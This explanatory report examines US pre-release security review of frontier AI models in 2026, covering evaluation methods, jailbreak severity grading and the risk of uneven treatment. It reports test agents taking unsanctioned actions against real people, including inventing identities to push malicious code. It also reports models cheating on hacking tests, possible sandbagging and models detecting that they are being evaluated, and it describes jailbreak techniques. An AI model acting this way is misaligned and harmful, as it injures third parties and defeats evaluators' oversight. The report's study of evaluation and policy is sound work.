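# Government security review of frontier AI models before release, and the risk that it is applied unevenly

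## What is a pre-release security review, and why did governments start asking for one?

In a pre-release security review, a government, or someone acting for it, examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer makes it widely available. Reviewers try to find out whether the model could help people break into computer systems or build weapons, and how well the developer can prevent that. Until 2026, such reviews in the United States were quiet, voluntary arrangements between a few companies and a small office in the Commerce Department. In June 2026, the federal government asked one developer to limit who could use its next model and restricted foreign access to a model that another developer had just released. Whether the government treats developers alike then became a practical question.

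The reviews concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses the term in much the same way. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later, so a government needs a rule for deciding which models to review. The United States has tried two rules, one based on the computing power used to train the model and the other on the model's measured skill at hacking.

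### Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them

Most of the recent concern comes from models' ability to hack. Software contains flaws, and someone who finds one before its maker does can write an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to get in. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described frontier models as able to find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex operations with minimal human input. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that defenders want the same skill, because a flaw must be found before anyone can repair it. Keeping a model from everyone therefore also makes software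 harder to defend.

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less direct. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but Bengio and colleagues found it hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits people. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, even though the tests had not shown that they would.

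Governments also worry about loss of human control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities this would require, though they were improving in relevant areas. Six months later, the Reuters journalist Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Those breaches are less serious than a loss of human control, but they raise a related concern.

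Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours and is far more serious. According to Bengio and colleagues, jailbreaking has become harder, but users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

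A reviewer can ask what the model can do with its safeguards off, or what a determined member of the public could get it to do with them on. The answers may differ widely for the same model, and a government has to decide which one to base the release decision on.

Timing matters because some releases are irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can still withdraw the model, though this causes some disruption for everyone who has built on it. A middle course is staged release, in which the developer first gives access to trusted partners, typically organisations such as banks or utilities that use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and later to the general public.

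### Four degrees of government involvement

In voluntary testing, a developer gives a government body access to its model. The body runs capability evaluations (tests of what the model can do) and reports the findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute.

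An agreed review window adds a fixed period in which the government has the model before others do. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access and disclaims any licensing requirement. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, determines which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to qualify. WilmerHale interpreted the order as letting developers decide when to launch.

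A request to limit release goes further, because officials want a say in who gets the model. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI to confine its next model to users the government had approved. A company may refuse, but it may also have federal contracts to protect or fear a harsher measure if it does. If every developer agrees for reasons like these, the result is de facto licensing, in which developers need government approval in practice though no law requires it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. An agreed window could also become obligatory in practice. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, expected that taking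 part might become an industry norm.

A developer that receives a binding order must by law either comply with it or contest it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can send an individual company an is-informed letter without prior public rulemaking. The letter is a notice that the company now needs a licence for a stated export. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, described such a letter restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model launched on a Tuesday in June 2026 and was offline by that Friday. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* saw this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model; earlier controls had covered shipments of chips and transfers of weights.

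A government doesn't have to take these measures in ascending order. Fable 5 was withdrawn ten days after the executive order that disclaimed licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the forced suspension would affect industry compliance. A company deciding whether to give officials access to a model has to consider how they might use the results.

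### How testing began in the United States

Formal government interest dates from the autumn of 2023, when governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" by the dangers they could pose, including weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

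The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required developers of such models to report on their training runs, their protection of the weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

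Later accounts sometimes overstate how strict this was. Semafor, for example, referred to Biden-era rules "requiring safety reviews". The text required companies to share the results of their own tests with the government but gave it no power to approve or refuse a release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) carries a correction on this point.

Government testing came through agreements instead. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body set up after the Biden order, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after public release, joint research on evaluation, and feedback to the companies in collaboration with the British institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson,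 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service later observed that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. Testing was uneven from the start, at least in that only two companies had signed.

President Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become CAISI, with a narrower brief. In it, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples do not include evasion of human control,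 which the Biden order had named.

By most accounts, the administration changed course because of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) described the worry that other models would soon be as capable and that their developers might be less cautious. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos by 5 May. But Mythos probably hastened a shift that had begun earlier. Officials were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models that public bodies use, and one of Axios' sources said this work predated Mythos.

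Officials disagreed about how far to go. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The comparison implies a licensing system, because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market. Others in the administration wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them. People at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating, and that the companies saw partnership as a way to avoid more drastic steps.

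During this debate, on 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and related research, and allow testing in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other agencies may take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. MeriTalk identified those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

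CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not released. The office therefore had real experience, but the total is little help in judging fairness. The announcement doesn't break it down by developer, and it may include evaluations of models already on the market.

### Selective application

Consistency began to matter once five large developers were under agreement and the government was ready to go beyond testing. The government applies review selectively if it treats developers differently when their models pose similar risks, but not if it holds back a more dangerous model and clears a safer one.

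It is hard to establish whether two models pose similar risks. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models already pose. By that measure, the first model to reach a given level of hacking skill adds a lot of risk and the fifth adds little, even if all five are equally capable. An official could therefore hold back the first model, clear the later ones and call the policy consistent. But that justification fails if the first model never reached the public, because the next model then adds just as much risk.

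Officials may apply reviews selectively for political reasons, favouring or punishing a company for something unrelated to its model. The action against Fable 5 is an obvious target for this suspicion because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" only months earlier, though that dispute does not establish why officials acted. The testers' independence also matters. By November 2026, CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

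Unequal access to the rules can produce the same result without any hostility. When the administration completed its voluntary tests in August 2026, a White House official did not immediately tell Rozen what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The White House invited Anthropic to a briefing, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was not public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Some secrecy is defensible, because developers could train their models for a published hacking test. But companies left out of the briefing cannot prepare for a threshold they have never seen.

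The remaining source is inconsistent measurement. Testers might examine one company's model with safeguards removed and a rival's with them in place, or have experts test one model for a month and another for a few days. They would then report different levels of danger for models that are much the same. This is more likely with two sets of evaluators, which the June order created by adding classified evaluation by national security agencies to the testing CAISI already did.

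Axios judged that GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos within weeks, so a month's delay for one company can erase its entire commercial lead. Customers need to know that a model they build on will stay available. *Sovereign by necessity?* records that after the June action, the French president warned that European governments could not rely on models that might be switched off overnight. Public safety is also at stake, because withdrawing one model while an equally capable one stays on sale leaves attackers with a substitute and disrupts defenders who were using the first. Such uneven treatment also gives developers a reason to stay out of voluntary review, and the Congressional Research Service had already warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join.

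## What can testers learn about a model before it is released?

Testers can learn a lot about how well a model hacks in a laboratory, but less about what would happen if everyone had it. They usually start by getting access to the model, then measure what it can do, try to defeat its safeguards, compare the results with what people can already do using other tools, and finally judge how much risk a release would add. Measurement can be inconsistent at any of these steps.

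### Access to the model

Developers train a model to refuse some requests and also add filters, which are often small AI systems called classifiers. They often switch off the filters for capability tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran without their filters, but every model kept its trained refusals. A model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it, so these scores may be too low.

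Testers can examine a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June 2026, and ran it on its own servers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its set-up was not lowering the model's performance. With a closed model, testers depend on the developer for access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5.

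AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. To match the conditions of a capable human attacker, AISI had switched off the classifiers and given its test agents open access to the internet. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek. AISI is now tightening its network controls, and will have to do so without making its tests unrealistically easy or hard.

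### Capability tests

The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag task. Testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system that has a weakness, and the model must exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. In April 2026 AISI gave Mythos Preview a set of these tasks, graded by difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

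A real intrusion takes many steps, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

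Neither range had active defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended network.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 relied on two hacking benchmarks. ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the vulnerability, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of milestones reached, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. The second benchmark, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.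 The table gives CAISI's scores in per cent, with standard errors.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

Mythos Preview has a clear lead at writing exploits on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher on the capture-the-flag challenges in CTF-Archive, but the margin is small enough to be chance. Axios's judgement in May that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos fits the CTF-Archive results much better than the ExploitBench results. A government that set its threshold on ExploitBench could cover Mythos Preview alone, but one that used CTF-Archive would struggle to justify covering Mythos Preview and not GPT-5.5.

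CAISI combines such results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and it estimates every θ and δ together from all the results. Exam boards can use much the same method to compare pupils who sat different papers. On CAISI's scale, 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. GLM-5.2's hacking score was level with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. A single score makes it easy to compare models over time, but it hides disagreements between benchmarks like the one in the table.

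### Attempts to defeat the safeguards

For its safeguard tests, CAISI turned the outer layer back on and used the American models as the public gets them. It gave each model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, which had no openly malicious purpose. Its refusals evidently depended more on the wording of a request than on the work involved. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did. CAISI regarded these results as a lower bound on the potential for misuse, because anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can remove its refusals.

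A dangerous capability and a weak safeguard are separate findings. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable 5 as offering no unique offensive capability because classifiers block dangerous requests. These are the developer's own assessments, but they show how two products could score alike on a capability test with the classifiers off and differently on a safeguard test. The two problems also need different remedies. A developer can improve a weak classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But the capability remains in the model, and becomes dangerous again if someone steals the weights or finds another way past the classifiers.

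No developer can promise that its safeguards will stop everyone. Anthropic considers full resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any model. Part of the difficulty is that attackers and defenders make the same requests. Either a program's owner or a thief may ask a model to look for flaws in it, and a classifier often has little besides the request to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak then tends to get through only requests within that margin, but a wide margin also blocks more requests from honest programmers.

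Testing cannot prove that a safeguard is complete, because people can phrase a request in endless ways. Testers who find no universal jailbreak may have missed one. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, but that February AISI had announced an automated technique that generated universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If officials could hold back a model for having any jailbreak, they could hold back every model or only the ones they chose.

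### Grading a jailbreak

A workable review therefore has to grade jailbreaks by severity. Anthropic drafted a scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted partners. Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

Capability gain is how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models. It scores highest when the output would speed up even an expert, and lower when the output mixes good answers with bad ones that only an expert could tell apart. Breadth is the range of offensive tasks the same technique unlocks, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability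 is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. An already public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero.

Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic would let assessors raise the level if it seemed to underestimate the danger, but never lower it.

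A jailbreak's rating on the first criterion depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that enabled a model to find it that month would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

These criteria would make officials explain what a jailbreak adds, whereas now they can just point out that one exists. Officials would still have plenty of discretion. Assessors must decide which tools count as widely available, and the answer changes whenever a rival releases a model. A government that adopted the scale could raise the severity level for one company's jailbreak but not for another's. The discoverability criterion also means that a researcher raises a jailbreak's severity by publishing it. Anthropic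 had an interest in the outcome, since it proposed the scale just after the government had restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak that the company considered minor.

### Comparison with existing tools and the judgement of added risk

Reviewers can measure the capability gain of a whole model by running the same tasks on models that are already available. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

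A reviewer who compared only the raw scores could underestimate the risk K3 adds, which looks modest by that comparison. The American models ran with their outer safeguards off, and the public can't use them that way. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within days. An attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model behind good filters.

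Delaying a release also has limited value. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking skill by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays the same, holding back a closed model gives defenders perhaps half a year before anyone can download something similar.

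The final judgement requires estimates that no benchmark supplies, such as how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to also weigh their models' benefits to defenders.

Reviewers must also choose a standard of proof. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking capabilities as defined in its own risk framework. By the end of September the company had released GPT-6 Astra broadly, and OpenAI (2026) stated that the model did meet the critical threshold. OpenAI chose both the standard of proof and the consequence of meeting it. If a government held back one company's model because it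 could not rule out a danger, but held back another's only after demonstrating one, it would treat the two companies differently even if their models' test results were identical.

### Short tests, uneven effort and models that notice

Testers often have little time. The institutes published their assessment of K3 a week after the model came out, and they could run only some of their tests because of how it was hosted. They had to estimate its overall hacking skill from ExploitBench alone, and reported a wider margin of error than for other models. A developer that joins the American scheme gives the government at most 30 days, and evaluators may need part of that time to check whether their results are genuine.

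Results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, testers let it use. Testers cap the number to limit the cost. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the longest hacking tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, counting length by how long a skilled person would take. That length rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a tight cap hides more of what they can do, and they are the models that governments want to review.

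Smaller choices about how a test is run can also affect scores. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics benchmarks dropped by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, but later the same month UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% and did not explain the difference. A difference of a few points is harmless in a research paper but could decide the outcome for a model close to a legal threshold.

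Some models may behave differently because they are being tested, for example by deliberately performing below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but monitoring by the developer can't settle the question. Models sometimes work out where they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an agent in a closed test environment that, despite countermeasures, identified AISI by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A model may also mistake a real situation for a fictional one. After the July accident, AISI could not establish how far Mythos 5 had believed that it was acting in a fictional scenario.

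Cheating, by contrast, raises scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the test software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff therefore review transcripts by hand, and CAISI has built a tool that searches old transcripts for cheating. These checks delay results, and AISI worries that pressure to keep pace with faster releases will leave too little time for them.

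Models also quickly become too capable for existing tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's annual AI Index that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". AISI's ranges are an example. A month after the first results on Mythos Preview, Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reported that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and K3 had done so once. A review of the first Mythos Preview would have been out of date within weeks, even though the product's name had not changed.

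Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that, according to AISI, the newest models were starting to exceed the limits of its testing framework. Once several models score close to the maximum, the test can no longer rank them, and a harder test is needed to show the differences. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security-testing company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber set, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's predecessor, solved 34. But a pass mark from the old test does not carry over to the new one, so developers whose models are tested before and after the change may face different standards.

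### How chance alone can cover the wrong model

Even a test with none of these problems can treat developers unequally. Suppose a government covers any model that solves at least 30 of 50 tasks. Model A has a true success rate of 57% and model B one of 63%, so only B should be covered. On average A solves 28.5 tasks and B solves 31.5, but chance typically moves each score by about 3.5 tasks, so the government could end up covering A and not B.

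If each task is an independent trial with the same success rate p, the probability of reaching the threshold is the sum, for k from 30 to 50, of C(50, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 50. Model A reaches the threshold 39% of the time. Model B reaches it 72% of the time and misses it 28% of the time. The government therefore covers the weaker model, A, and leaves out the stronger, B, in about one case in nine (0.39 × 0.28 ≈ 0.11), even though it favours no one. It correctly covers B and leaves out A only 44% of the time, and in the remaining 45% it covers both or neither.

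More tasks reduce the error, here with the threshold kept at 60%.

| Number of tasks | Weaker model covered | Stronger model missed | Only the weaker model covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 28% | 11% |
| 200 | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| 500 | 10% | 8% | 0.7% |

Testers need four times as many tasks to halve the random error in a percentage score. Real benchmarks also violate the assumption that tasks are independent. All 41 tasks in ExploitBench concern the same piece of software, so a model that is especially good with that software will do well on many of them. Adding similar tasks would therefore reduce the error less than the table indicates. Adding tasks would not correct a bias in the procedure, such as a larger token budget for one model than for the other.

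A single reversal near the threshold is thus poor evidence of favouritism, though a series of errors against the same company would be much harder to explain by chance. Outsiders can't work out the error rate for the American threshold because the benchmark is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Testers could at least concentrate on models close to the threshold. AISI has released a tool that helps them do this by continuing an evaluation when uncertainty is high and stopping it when the estimate is precise enough.

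## What does the United States' 2026 review framework ask of developers?

Under Executive Order 14409, the government asks developers of models with strong hacking abilities to show them to it before any other outside organisation gets them, and to choose the first outside users together with officials. Developers can decline. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and gave officials 60 days to work out the details, which they did in a separate framework that the White House has kept private. Developers that officials did not brief have to rely on the order's text and on press reports based on accounts from people who attended the briefings.

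### The terms of the order

Section 3 of the White House text puts three officials in charge of designing the scheme. They are the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. They must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary.

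Their first task is to create a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials. The Commerce Secretary is not among them, so the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has no stated role in that decision, although it helps design the process.

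The wording is looser than most accounts of it. Read narrowly, the sentence about the NSA director covers only setting the threshold, not deciding which models meet it. A separate clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without specifying who answers. The Federation of American Scientists assumed that the director does both, which is probably how it works in practice, since the agency that sets a classified threshold is best placed to apply it. The threshold covers only hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model, although CAISI could still test it under its own voluntary agreements.

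Under the order, developers can choose to ask whether a model under development qualifies, to give the government access to it if it does, and to work with officials to select trusted partners.

The order allows the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", which normally happens before public release. Many reports have simplified this limit. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a window of up to 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to preview a model to trusted partners from 10 September and release it to everyone on 1 October. Under the order, the government could get the model as early as 11 August, 51 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the earliest date would be 1 September, nine days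 before the partners get it. The order sets no maximum length for the partner stage and no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could offer officials just one week.

Under the order, the developer and the government "collaborate" on choosing trusted partners, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. An earlier section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get better cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order sets no selection criteria, no rule for settling disagreements between a developer and officials, and no procedure for organisations they turn down.

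The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for records. Its court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), complains that the government did not identify the participating companies or the legal authority for the clearinghouse.

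The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the disclaimer applies only to section 3 and another clause preserves agencies' authority under other laws. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days later, it did not rely on section 3. The order also gives officials no power to extend the 30 days or stop a release if they find something alarming. They would have to persuade the developer or use another law.

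The order doesn't promise developers that a model will stay on the market after officials review it, and it states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A company could not sue based on the order alone if officials kept its model for six weeks or finished a rival's review sooner.

### From the May draft to the signed order

The Office of the National Cyber Director led the early discussions. Axios reported that the office held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies in late April and another with their trade groups. On 19 May it briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models, on a planned executive order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information, said that intelligence and other agencies would review advanced models before release and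 that Trump might sign the order as early as 21 May.

Trump did not sign that day. The website Tech Jack Solutions reported that the White House withdrew the draft on 21 May and that the draft had contained a mandatory 90-day government review. A day earlier, Reuters had described the planned framework as voluntary. The two accounts could be reconciled if the draft had offered a voluntary review of up to 90 days, but the 90-day figure has weaker support than the rest of the story. The review period plausibly shrank from 90 days to 30, but it is much less certain that the White House gave up a mandatory review.

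In a May letter to the White House, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended selecting developers for review instead of individual models, arguing that a system's abilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power available to it. The order instead set a threshold for models. This could cause trouble, because AISI's results with larger token budgets suggest that a model that falls below the threshold in one set-up might cross it in another without any change to its weights.

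The large developers wanted different things from Washington, according to 高's August summary of their positions. Anthropic favoured mandatory testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI wanted a single federal standard in place of differing state laws. Google proposed an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued through an open-weight alliance against early restrictions on models themselves. The signed order is closer to Google's position than to Anthropic's because it relies on developers' consent. But most of these proposals concerned legislation, and they do not establish whose lobbying, if anyone's, changed the draft.

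In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models. The signed order gave the Commerce Secretary only a consulting role. By August, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly leading the work jointly with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with no single department or official in charge of dealing with companies. A developer therefore has to satisfy several offices and has no obvious one to hold responsible for an inconsistent decision.

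### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News confirmed this but got no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). White House staff went through the text with companies on 4 August. The text may not have been quite final, because Forlini (2026), writing for Fortune that day, called it the current draft, and 高 reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting.

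Accounts differ on who saw the framework, which matters for fairness. 高 reported that more than ten companies sent representatives, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be right, since Semafor learned that the invitations mentioned a second, unspecified event.

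Reporters also disagree about what the leading developers knew beforehand. According to Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor's sources said that these three companies and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Perhaps they commented on an early version but did not see the final one. If Axios is right, three developers had a chance to shape rules that would also apply to their competitors. The White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three, but the others may not have had the same chance.

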